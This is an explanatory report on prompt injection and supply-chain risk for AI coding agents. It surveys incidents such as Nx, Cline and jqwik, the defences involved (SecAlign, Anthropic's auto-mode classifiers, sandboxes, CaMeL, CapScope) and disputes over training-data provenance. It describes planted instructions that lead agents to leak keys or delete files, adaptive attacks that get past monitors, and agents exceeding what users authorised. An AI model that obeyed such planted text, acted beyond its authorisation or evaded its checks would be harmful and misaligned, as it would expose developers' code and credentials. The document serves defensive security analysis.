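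Two later cases, both described above, are harder to classify. The maintainer of jqwik hid a deletion instruction in his own project, and Mandiant reported an intrusion in which it isn't clear how the attacker took over the coding assistant.

| Incident | Who acted | Did a model obey planted text? | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | An intruder who altered the extension's code | No, according to Amazon | None to customers, according to Amazon |
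| Nx, August 2025 | Thieves with a stolen publishing token | Some agents obeyed malware that was already running | Stolen credentials, and private repositories made public |
| Cline, February 2026 | An unknown person with a stolen publishing token | Probably, when the token was stolen | An unwanted agent installed, from about 4,000 downloads |
| jqwik, May 2026 | The library's own maintainer | Reportedly yes, in some agents | No known count of developers who lost files |
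| Software company in Mandiant's report, September 2026 | An unidentified attacker | Unclear | Stolen tokens and source code, and about 100 infected repositories |

Of these five attacks, only Cline seems to be one where text planted by an outsider probably led an agent to give up something valuable. In the two with the best-documented thefts, Nx and the intrusion in Mandiant's report, a poisoned package caused much of the damage. A company that worries only about prompt injection could easily overlook the risk from packages its developers install.

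Attackers are publishing malicious instructions for agents to find. Liu and colleagues cite a scan by the security company Snyk of 3,984 agent skills from the largest public collections. Snyk found critical security problems in 13.4% of them. Of the skills it confirmed as malicious, 91% combined prompt injection with conventional malware. Publishing a skill required only a text file and a week-old GitHub account. The scan didn't measure how many developers installed the flawed or malicious skills, or how many had agents that obeyed them.

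### What missing reports can show

There are still few confirmed cases in which planted text made a stranger's coding agent leak private code. That could mean such attacks are rare, or that victims rarely discover them.

A case becomes public only if the victim notices something wrong, traces it to the agent, finds the text that misled it, and decides to tell people. If, hypothetically, 1,000 attacks succeeded in a year, victims might notice 100, trace 20 of those to planted text, and publish five. Five cases would also become public if only 20 attacks succeeded and victims noticed, traced and published a quarter of them. Estimating the number of successful attacks from public reports therefore requires some estimate of how often victims find out.

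Poor records make it especially difficult to trace a leak to an injection. An investigator needs the agent's context from just before the harmful tool call, and a record of commands doesn't include it. Even Liu and colleagues, who controlled the machines in their experiment, recorded only the commands and the changed code, because the code editors restricted access to their internal logs. A company that investigates a leak months later may have even less, and the model provider, which received the full context, may have deleted it by then.

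The lack of reports is better evidence against some attacks than others. If planted text were deleting files on thousands of machines, developers would complain within hours, and people did discover the Nx and Cline packages on the day they appeared. It is therefore reasonable to doubt that a large, destructive campaign has gone unnoticed. But if an agent once copied a private file into a web request, or removed an ownership check from an online shop's code, the file would still be in place and the shop would still work, so the victim would have no reason to look.

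## Which defences reduce the risk, and by how much?

Some defences are meant to detect an attack before the agent acts on it. Others limit what the agent can do if an attack gets through. A newer group changes the agent's design so that text from untrusted sources can't determine its actions. The defences with the strongest guarantees also tend to reduce how much ordinary work the agent can complete.

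### Recognising an attack

One defence, described earlier, trains a model to rank instructions by source. A related method, SecAlign, trains a model to prefer answers that ignore injected instructions. Maloyan and Namiot report that SecAlign cut attack success from 96% to 2%. Tool makers can also change the prompt. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that its origin is clearer to the model, and sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after that text.

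These methods leave the agent with all its tools and require no extra work from the developer. But they still depend on the model classifying each piece of text correctly, and an attacker can search for wording that it misclassifies. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection with adaptive attacks. The attacks beat most of the defences over 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most had reported near-zero attack success. A low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks may therefore show only that the defence stops those attacks.

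A tool maker can also add separate classifiers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two. One, a probe, scans each tool result before the agent reads it and adds a warning if the text looks like an injection. The other checks the agent's proposed actions. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so planted text can't reach it directly and a misled agent can't use those explanations to justify an action. In the parcelrate example, this classifier would receive the request to get the tests running and the call to create a file in the home folder, but not the README that prompted the call.

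On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the action classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The last figure is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user.

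The action classifier doesn't check edits to files inside the project. Anthropic exempts these edits because the developer can review them later in the project's history. If planted text led the agent to remove the ownership check from the online shop's invoice code, this classifier would not check the change.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with 72 injection scenarios and 10 attempts at each. No attempt succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks off. If that average covers the same three models, it is about two successes in 2,160 attempts, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent.

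Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, Codex's automatic reviewer, turned on, a reduction of more than two thirds. The attacks were tuned to an older Claude model, so this wasn't an adaptive test of OpenAI's or Anthropic's reviewer.

### What the "over 85%" figure covers

In their January 2026 review of 78 studies and 18 defences, Maloyan and Namiot report that adaptive attacks succeed against state-of-the-art defences over 85% of the time. They ran no replications, and they use the figure for two different things.

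Maloyan and Namiot list the rates at which adaptive attacks got past six detection filters, and they attribute these results to Nasr and colleagues. The rates range from 78% to 93% and average about 86%, with two of the six below 85%. These are add-on filters tested mainly on general benchmarks, not complete coding tools with sandboxes and approval prompts.

The other measure, from a benchmark called MCPSecBench, is the share of attack types that compromised at least one platform. It can be very high even if each platform resists most attacks. Suppose there are ten attack types and five platforms, and each type works on exactly two platforms. The score is 100% because every type compromises at least one platform, yet the average platform resists six of the ten types.

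The evidence suggests that filters with excellent scores in their makers' tests often fail once an attacker adapts to them. Neither figure shows that 85% of attacks succeed against all coding tools. Maloyan and Namiot's vulnerability ratings range from low for Claude Code to critical for Cursor. They rated Claude Code low partly because it required confirmation for tool use, which auto mode has since changed. Their paper also counts 18 defences in the abstract but 12 in the list of contributions.

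### Limiting what a deceived agent can do

The operating system enforces a sandbox, so a request for a forbidden file fails no matter how convincing the planted text was. According to *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), Codex by default runs each task in an isolated container with no access to the host computer's files or network. An attack that requires a connection the container lacks will fail every time unless the sandbox has a flaw or someone loosens its restrictions.

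People open gaps in a sandbox because the agent needs a network connection to install packages and credentials to deploy programs. Anthropic calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that needs the network or the host machine breaks the isolation. *LACUNA* (2026) points out that a sandbox acts only while a script is running, so it may stop the script halfway and leave files in an inconsistent state.

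For network access, Maloyan and Namiot recommend listing the permitted destinations instead of the forbidden ones, since nobody can list every address an attacker might use. Neither kind of list controls what the agent sends to a permitted address. *LACUNA* similarly criticises access rules in general, because they can restrict which resources an agent may use but not how information flows inside a permitted operation. GitLost worked because the agent was allowed both to read the private file and to post the comment.

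Credentials should grant as little access as possible and expire as soon as possible. If the publishing token in the Cline case had expired after an hour, it would probably have been useless by the time somebody released the altered package. A read-only token on a CI runner prevents a misled agent from publishing a release or changing the repository, though the agent can still leak whatever the token lets it read.

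Permissions also need to name particular files or repositories. Maloyan and Namiot note that a Claude Code skill can limit which types of tool the agent uses but not what it uses them on, so a skill with permission to read can read any file.

These limits are easier to apply to an agent in the provider's cloud, because it starts with little access. A local agent starts with the developer's own access, and someone has to remove parts of it without breaking her work. If the parcelrate README misled a cloud agent, the unwanted file would appear on a temporary machine, whereas on a laptop it would appear in the developer's home folder, beside her access keys.

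Running the agent in the cloud gives little protection when the attacker's target is the code itself. The agent still has to return its changes, and they can include a vulnerability such as a missing ownership check. The developer also reviews only the result, so they aren't there to notice an odd command while the agent works. The cloud agent is still the better choice for a company worried mainly about stolen laptop credentials.

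### CaMeL: planning before reading

An agent can also decide on its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In 2023 Willison proposed splitting an agent into a privileged model, which plans and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) develops this idea. Its privileged model writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). A special interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

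Suppose a developer asks such an agent to update parcelrate to the newest version in its online changelog and run the tests. The plan might look like this:

```
changelog = fetch_changelog("parcelrate")
version = ask_quarantined_model("Which version is newest?", changelog, VersionNumber)
set_dependency("parcelrate", version)
report = run_tests()
show_user(report)
```

1. The privileged model writes this program from the developer's request and the descriptions of the tools. It hasn't read the changelog, so nothing in the changelog can add a call or change the order of the calls. Computer scientists call this order the program's control flow.

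2. The interpreter fetches the changelog and tags it as text from an outside page. An attacker has added a sentence telling coding agents to upload the project's access keys.

3. The quarantined model reads the changelog. It has no tool for uploading anything, and the interpreter accepts only a version number as its answer. The attacker could still make it give the wrong number, perhaps that of an old version with a known flaw.

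4. The version number inherits the changelog's tag. Before changing the dependency, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call. A sensible policy would accept only versions the company has approved, or ask the developer.

5. The interpreter runs the tests and shows the developer the result. This executes parcelrate's own code, so the agent still needs a sandbox.

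*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that the tags, called capabilities, record a value's source and who may read it. The policies use them to stop attacks in which the plan is right but the data is wrong. Someone has to write and maintain those policies. Each policy checks one tool call at a time, so it is hard to express a rule about the whole job, such as closing every ticket the agent opens. *CaMeLoT* adds a check of the complete plan before any tool runs.

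The example suits CaMeL because a developer can describe the whole job in advance. If the tests had failed, the privileged model couldn't have read the error message and chosen the next step, which is most of what a coding agent does. The plan could include a step where the quarantined model writes a repair, but text from strangers might then shape that repair. In the invoice example, the quarantined model could read the false bug report and return code without the ownership check. No extra tool call would occur and CaMeL's guarantee about control flow would hold, but the shop would still lose the check unless a policy or a reviewer stopped the edit.

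### What the AgentDojo scores show

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attack cases. The tasks cover office work, Slack, banking and travel, but not software development. Maloyan and Namiot report that CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security. Later tests by other researchers found a greater loss in performance.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed | Source |
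|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 86.6% | *The Same Zero* |
| Stronger wording in the prompt | 1.9% | 87.7% | *The Same Zero* |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 25.0% | *The Same Zero* |
| Progent, which checks calls against written rules | 3.8% | 60.8% | *SecureClaw* |
| SecureClaw | 0.6% | 60.8% | *SecureClaw* |
| CaMeL, adapted | 0.0% | 29.9% | *SecureClaw* |

*The Same Zero* (2026) and *SecureClaw* (2026) used different test conditions, so only rows from the same source are comparable. The tool filter makes the model choose its tools at the start and disables the others. It stopped every attack but also prevented three quarters of the useful work. CaMeL's result of 29 completed tasks out of 97 may understate what its makers could achieve, because it comes from a competing system's comparison that used an adapted version of CaMeL.

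The data policies account for part of the drop in completed tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 7 of 21 Slack tasks with policies on, and that turning them on reduced the number completed by a similar system, TypeGuard, from 15 to 8. In the banking tasks, planning before reading the data was enough to stop about two thirds of the attacks. A tool maker might therefore get much of the protection from a fixed plan alone, though the remaining third would include attacks that corrupt the data the plan uses.

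Fixing the plan in advance can also reduce the number of tasks agents complete. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL without any policies on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks for groups of agents. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better models may write better plans, which would make CaMeL more practical over time.

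Peters-Gill and colleagues also found a gap in CaMeL that matters for coding tools, which increasingly hand parts of a job to other agents. One CaMeL agent can place untrusted text in the request it sends to a second, which treats the whole request as a trusted instruction and plans accordingly. In their multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks on GPT-4.1 succeeded 36.1% of the time without CaMeL, 0.5% with each agent protected separately, and 0% once the agents passed outside text through a separate channel. No attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded even without CaMeL, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger adaptive attacks might still work on it.

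Tracking data may not stop every leak either. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which private notes contain either 0 or 1, and an injected answer makes the program branch on that value. An observer who can tell which branch ran learns the contents of the notes, although the agent never sent them. To prevent this, the tags have to follow the program's choices as well as its data.

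### Simpler designs, and one for coding agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends six patterns, of which CaMeL is the most elaborate. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

The strictest pattern is the action selector, which turns a request into one of a few preset actions and never reads the results. A coding version might offer only "run the tests" and "build the project". In plan-then-execute, the agent lists its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted, though what it reads can still alter the content of those calls. In map-reduce, isolated models each examine one document and return a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no. This would suit a search for every source file that uses an outdated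 function. Willison proposed the dual model pattern, and CaMeL extends it by having the privileged model write a program. The sixth pattern, context minimisation, removes the user's prompt once the agent has acted on it, in case the prompt contained text the user had copied from an attacker's page.

For software engineering agents, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having a quarantined model convert outside documentation into a formal description of the documented functions, with names of at most 30 characters. The coding agent would read only that description, which would make an injection much harder to deliver but would remove the explanations and examples that make documentation useful. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a post about the paper, Willison (2025) wonders whether an attacker could fit a harmful instruction into a function name that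 short.

Meta's Rule of Two is easier to apply because a team can use it without rebuilding the agent. For example, one session could read strangers' bug reports without access to anything private or the ability to make changes, while another edits the code without reading the reports. But the second session still needs a description of what to fix, and a free-text summary from the first may contain the attacker's words, much as happened between CaMeL agents. Instead, a person could write the summary, or the first session could fill in a form with fixed choices.

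The closest 2026 work on a real coding workflow is CapScope, described in *Authority Is Not a String*. It lets the agent read, react and change its plan, but fixes its permissions in advance. Before the agent opens any file, a model uses the developer's request and the project's file names to predict which permissions the task needs. Ordinary software then freezes those permissions and stores them outside the context. When the main agent delegates a step, the helper receives only the permissions for that step. For example, planted text in test output can't make the helper that runs the tests edit source code, because that helper doesn't have permission to edit it.

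The experiment covered five small Python repairs, with text planted in five kinds of place and three trials of each combination. With no restrictions, the attacker's action took place in 47 of the 75 runs. A general list of forbidden commands and paths reduced this only to 46, because the attacks used ordinary project operations. Permissions tailored to the task but shared by every helper reduced it to 33, and CapScope reduced it to 3. All three of those successful attacks came through the AGENTS.md rules file.

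CapScope completed 68 repairs, compared with 72 for the unrestricted agent, a much smaller loss than in most CaMeL tests. Its runs took an average of 316 seconds, compared with 145, partly because the model kept retrying blocked actions. The experiment used only one model, qwen3.5-flash, and doesn't show how well the method predicts permissions for a large job. CapScope also can't stop a helper from misusing a permission it needs. For example, the helper that edits source code could still remove an ownership check. A permitted test command can also run hostile code from the project, so the agent needs a sandbox as well.

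### What human approval adds

An approval prompt shows a developer the proposed command or edit but not the text in the context that led to it, so she has to judge the action without knowing whether a stranger suggested it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless.

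A controlled study provides stronger evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command 143 times (13.6%), while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

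The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no code of their own to protect, so developers may do better on real projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. The testers had rejected only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed, so adding a routine approval prompt behind the classifier would have raised the total caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

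Many developers had already weakened manual approval. By Anthropic's count, 62% of users had turned off permission checks at some time or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Auto mode adds protection for these people, but Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every command carefully. Anthropic still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

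Auto mode falls back to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. When nobody is present, as on a CI runner, it stops the program instead. A person may therefore be asked to approve actions caused by a persistent injection, and they need to know that the prompt appeared because the classifier kept blocking actions.

Approval may work better when users make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans because they dislike the approach rather than see a danger, but they do seem to read the plans. A developer could likewise review CapScope's list of permissions once, before the agent has read any hostile text. Maloyan and Namiot suggest reducing the number of permission requests by letting the agent read project files silently, logging its edits, asking about shell commands and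 network requests, and blocking access to credentials.

### Whether layers are enough

Anthropic argues that an imperfect classifier is still valuable because an attack must evade the probe, mislead the agent, and produce an action that the second classifier allows. In April 2025, Willison had already argued against relying on AI to detect attacks, writing that in application security "99% is a failing grade" because an attacker's job is to find the remaining 1%. He adds that websites would be compromised within moments if their protection against SQL injection failed 1% of the time.

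Layers multiply their protection only if they fail on different attacks. For two classifiers,

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses})$$

If two defences each miss 10% of attacks, and their misses are independent, 1% of attacks get past both. But the attacks that get past the first may be the ones that look most like ordinary work. If the second misses half of those, 5% get past both. Anthropic reduces this overlap by hiding tool results from the action classifier. That doesn't help when the harmful action fits the user's request, as in Khlaaf and Milanov's geopy experiment, where the user had asked for security testing and the agent ran what looked like a security checker.

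Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they and their defences depend on current language models. Anthropic says that auto mode leaves some risk, so the dispute is mostly about how much risk is acceptable. A defence that misses a few percent of attacks may be tolerable for an agent whose worst mistake is a bad edit that someone will review. It is much harder to justify for an agent on a CI runner that reads strangers' bug reports and holds a token for publishing software, because one successful attack could reach every user. The company that publishes the software can take that token away from the agent, which protects the release even against an attack that no classifier recognises.

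## Why is the origin of training data treated as a supply-chain question?

Sandboxes and classifiers protect a coding agent mainly against text it reads while it works. They offer much less protection against a model that learned to write insecure code during training. The likelihood of this depends on who supplied the model and its training data. Security engineers already ask such questions about third-party software, and they call the concern supply-chain risk.

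Programmers build most software from parts that other people wrote. An online shop might have a few thousand lines of its own code and several hundred open-source packages, many of which depend on further packages. If any of these packages has a flaw, the shop's software has it too, even if nobody there has heard of the package. The developers who installed the harmful versions of Nx did nothing unusual. Companies manage this risk by listing their components, checking that each file matches what its publisher released, and replacing a component when someone reports a fault in it.

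A hosted model is another component with its own suppliers. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) describes three ways to attack this supply chain. An attacker can publish harmful material on web pages that a model developer later collects for training, train an existing model further on poisoned data and distribute the result, or alter a model's weights during storage or transfer.

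The coalition recommends that developers keep a manifest of their training data, including the data for fine-tuning and validation. For each source, it would list the exact version, where it came from, a hash of the contents, the number of tokens, and any processing of the raw data. This is roughly what training-data provenance means in practice. A manifest can show whether the data has changed, but not whether it is harmless. If a source later turns out to be poisoned, though, the developer can find out which models used it.

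### How a model differs from other components

A customer who distrusts an ordinary program can, as a last resort, have an expert take the finished program apart and work out what it does, even without the source code. Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that nobody can do anything close to this with a language model, even when its weights are public. Semgrep sells security tools, but few researchers would dispute the point.

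The way training works explains much of the difficulty. In simplified form, each training step changes the weights like this:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g(\theta_t, B_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, and $B_t$ is the batch of examples used in the next step. The function $g$ gives the direction in which changing the weights would most increase the model's error on that batch, so training moves a small distance, set by $\eta$, the opposite way. After $T$ steps, the weights are

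$$\theta_T = \theta_0 - \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g(\theta_t, B_t)$$

The customer of an open-weight model gets the final weights, $\theta_T$, which combine the updates from all the training batches. She doesn't get the batches themselves and can't work them out from the weights, much as nobody can recover a year of shopping receipts from a bank balance. A model may repeat particular passages it was trained on, but these don't provide a full list of its data. The customer of a hosted model doesn't get the weights either.

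Software engineers can sometimes check a program's origin by having several people build it from the same source code and comparing the results bit by bit. This rarely works for large models, because even someone with all the data would have to repeat the training run's timing and arithmetic. Cursor itself probably couldn't produce exactly the same coding model twice, judging by the training process described in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). The reinforcement learning ran on graphics processors in three regions, with some machines attempting coding tasks while others updated the weights. New weights could arrive in the middle of an attempt. In one part of the calculation, replacing exact division with a faster approximation made training break down after about a hundred steps.

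A fault in training data is harder to contain than a bug in a software package. If a date-handling package has a bug, an engineer can find the code that calls it and replace the package. A model has no separate part for each dataset. It uses the same weights to write login code, invoicing code and test scripts, so nobody can rule out an effect on any of them by looking at where the data came from.

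Semgrep compares the risk of building one model from another to a problem that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in a 1984 lecture. A compiler, the program that turns source code into a runnable program, could secretly add a back door to everything it compiled, including later versions of itself. Someone reading the compiler's source code would find nothing wrong, because the back door came from the older compiler that had built it.

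### Four questions in one word

People use "provenance" to refer to at least four questions about a model. Suppliers often answer only some of them, so it helps to ask each one separately.

| Question | Harm people fear | What the customer of a hosted model can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the pretraining data come from? | Hidden behaviour from poisoned text, and legal claims over copied code | The data, and usually a full list of its sources |
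| Which base model did the developer start from? | Weaknesses inherited from another company's model, and breaches of its licence | The weights, which an expert could compare with those of known models |
| What further training or distillation followed? | Hidden behaviour added later, and weaknesses copied from a second model | The added data, and often when the provider replaced the weights |
| Does customers' code enter later training? | Disclosure of secrets or private code to other users | Which sessions the provider used, and whether its filters caught the secrets |

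In the formula, the base model is the starting point $\theta_0$, and everything else enters through the training batches. $\theta_0$ is a set of random numbers if the developer trains from scratch, but a developer who builds on someone else's model starts with the result of a training run it didn't control.

Pretraining data is the hardest to account for because there is so much of it, from so many unknown contributors. The next section covers experiments on how little poisoned text an attacker would need. Semgrep wrote in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. A more ordinary concern is legal, since open-source licences often require people who copy code to credit its author, and some require them to publish their own program under the same terms. If a model reproduces a long passage from such a project, the developer who accepts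 it may not know that these conditions exist.

Full disclosure is possible for at least some models. VentureBeat notes that Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Super and Nemotron-Cascade 2 in March 2026 with their weights, training datasets and reinforcement learning recipes. Users can't inspect every document, but researchers can search the data for suspicious content.

Distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, complicates the question of origin. Suppose a company has a large model write a million solutions to programming problems and trains a smaller model on them. If the large model tends to leave out a security check, the small one may learn to do the same. Even a complete and accurate list of the company's training files won't include the data that led the large model to omit the check. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore wants developers to document any model they used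 for distillation or trained further. Distillation may also create a legal problem, because some providers' terms forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs.

### Composer 2

Cursor's Composer 2 is the clearest case of a coding tool whose customers didn't know which base model they were using. The question had already come up in October 2025, when Willison noticed that Cursor had announced its first model, Composer 1, without saying whether it had trained the model from scratch or started from an open-weight one. When asked directly on Hacker News, Cursor researcher Sasha Rush replied that the company's main focus was reinforcement learning after pretraining, which didn't answer the question.

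Cursor launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) credited the improvement to "our first continued pretraining run". Continued pretraining starts from an existing model, but the post didn't name one. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg the model was trained only on code and couldn't write poems or help with taxes.

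Within hours, a developer known as Fynn found the name of the base model. He ran a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet, on his own computer and sent Cursor's traffic through it. VentureBeat reports that one outgoing request contained a model identifier beginning "kimi-k2p5-rl". The first part points to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and "rl" is a common abbreviation for reinforcement learning. Fynn said that Composer 1.5 had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. The Decoder instead reports that Moonshot employees found the connection by examining the model themselves, though both accounts may be true.

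Fynn relied on a label and hadn't examined any weights, so he would have learned nothing if Cursor had given the model a neutral name, and he would have been misled if the label had been wrong. Cursor's confirmation settled the matter. Financial Express reported that Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, wrote that Composer 2 had started from an open-source base. Sanger called the failure to mention Kimi "a miss" and promised to name the base next time.

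In a statement of 20 March, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation. It added that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, under an "authorized commercial partnership". VentureBeat still questions whether Cursor had at first met the attribution terms of Kimi's licence. Moonshot's statement doesn't mention those terms, but it makes a dispute between the two companies seem unlikely.

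Robinson also said that about a quarter of the compute (the total calculation) behind Composer 2 went into the base, and Cursor's own training accounted for the rest. The Decoder describes this as a quarter of the pretraining, but VentureBeat and Financial Express report it as a share of the total. Either way, the figure doesn't show how much of the model's behaviour comes from Kimi, because later training might overwrite some habits and leave others almost untouched.

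Cursor's test results fit this. On its own benchmark, CursorBench, Composer 2 scored 61.3 and Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0, so the extra training clearly changed the model a great deal. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which uses bug fixes from public projects in several programming languages, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 in Cursor's test and 73.0 in Moonshot's report. Neither benchmark measures whether a hidden weakness survived the extra training.

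The technical report, which came out later in March, names Kimi K2.5 as the base model. Cursor chose it after testing how well candidate models predicted Cursor's internal code, what they knew about programming, how well they kept track of changing information, and how efficiently they ran. Cursor then trained Kimi on more text, briefly fine-tuned it on coding tasks, and applied a large amount of reinforcement learning. The report calls Kimi a general-purpose model, so Sanger's remark about training only on code can't describe the whole of Composer 2. It describes the additional text as "code-dominated" but doesn't list the sources in its account of that stage, so customers learned what the base model was but got only a partial answer about the data.

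Cursor kept Sanger's promise by listing "Built on Kimi K2.5" among the main points of its Composer 2.5 release note. Cursor says 85% of the compute went to additional training. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that the company was already training a much larger successor from scratch. Cursor's maker has since told a congressional inquiry that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Considers Dropping Chinese AI Models*.

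A model's undisclosed origin isn't evidence of a defect. Nobody in these accounts reported a back door or an unusual weakness in Composer 2, and naming Kimi on the first day wouldn't have made the model any safer. A Chinese base model also doesn't mean that customers' code goes to China, because a company can run the weights on its own servers, as GitHub and Microsoft do with Copilot's Kimi model.

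Because Cursor kept quiet about using Kimi, customers couldn't consider it when deciding whether and how to use Composer. A government contractor might have a rule against Chinese models, and a cautious company might want to follow security research on Kimi in case it applies to Composer. VentureBeat speculates that Cursor kept quiet because of Kimi's Chinese backers and Cursor's own image as a research company, while The Decoder speculates that it didn't want to admit that it couldn't build a leading model alone.

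### Whether a customer's code becomes training data

A customer may care less about a model's origin than about where her own code goes, which depends mostly on her account type.

| Provider | Individual accounts | Business accounts |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Trains on interaction data unless the user opts out | Doesn't train on it |
| Cursor | May train on code and prompts unless the user turns on Privacy Mode | Privacy Mode is on by default for teams, and an administrator can enforce it |
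| Anthropic | Trains on the data if the user allows it | Doesn't train generative models on it unless the customer opts in |
| OpenAI | May train on ChatGPT and Codex conversations unless the user opts out | Doesn't train on business or API data by default |

GitHub changed its terms most recently. Since 24 April 2026, it has trained models on what it calls interaction data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless the user opts out. GitHub says this can include prompts and code snippets sent to Copilot, the code around the cursor, suggestions the user accepted or changed, comments, file names, and repository structure. It says training on Microsoft employees' interactions had already led users to accept more suggestions in several languages. Students and teachers with a free Pro plan are exempt, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*.

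GitHub also says that it doesn't train on private repositories "at rest", but this doesn't cover code sent to Copilot. Suppose a developer on the Pro plan keeps an online shop's code in a private repository and asks Copilot to fix the invoice page. Copilot sends the invoice code to the model, so that code becomes interaction data, and GitHub may train on it. GitHub won't train on files in the repository that are never included in a request.

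GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) says the company may share the data with affiliates, including Microsoft, which must respect the user's opt-out. It won't give the data to outside model providers for their own training. GitHub uses filters to detect and remove sensitive data, but doesn't say there how often they miss something. It stops collecting data when a user opts out. Users can also ask it to delete stored personal data, but deletion doesn't undo the data's effect on a model already trained on it.

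When Cursor's Privacy Mode is off, the company "may use and store codebase data, prompts, editor actions, code snippets", according to a copy of its terms from 9 September 2026 archived by ConductAtlas. When the mode is on, Cursor promises not to train on customer data, and its agreements prevent model providers from storing or training on that data, although providers may still scan prompts for abuse. Individual users have to turn the mode on themselves, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. These terms predate the change of name to Grok Build.

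Cursor also learns from its users faster than most companies. It says it treats their interactions with Composer as reward signals and releases improved versions of the model several times a day. A reward signal can be as simple as whether the user kept an edit, so the model doesn't necessarily learn the code itself. But the version of Composer a customer uses on Tuesday may differ slightly from the one that was tested for security on Monday.

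A company with a business contract can still lose this protection if an employee uses a personal account. GitHub says it excludes interaction data from enterprise-owned repositories, but that exclusion doesn't cover code that someone has copied into a personal project. In response, Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* allows Copilot on university code only through university-managed licences, unless the user has turned off training and obtained written approval in advance.

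### When a model repeats its training data

People worry about customers' code entering training because models sometimes reproduce their training data word for word. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed this in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021). They generated large amounts of text with OpenAI's GPT-2 and searched it for passages to which the model assigned unusually high probability. This recovered hundreds of exact passages from the training data, including code and people's contact details, some of which had appeared in only one document.

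Huang, Li and colleagues tested coding tools more directly in *Your Code Secret Belongs to Me* (2024). They took public GitHub files that contained passwords or access keys, removed the secrets, and asked tools including Copilot to fill in the gaps. Some of the suggestions were real credentials from GitHub, and two of those still worked. The secrets were already public, but someone who deletes a leaked key from her project may not realise that a model has learned it.

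More recent evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models must fix real bugs from public projects. The correct fixes are also public. The Composer 2 report notes that OpenAI stopped publishing scores on it after finding that leading models could produce the reference fixes from memory. So newer models still memorise code, at least from popular projects that may appear many times in the training data.

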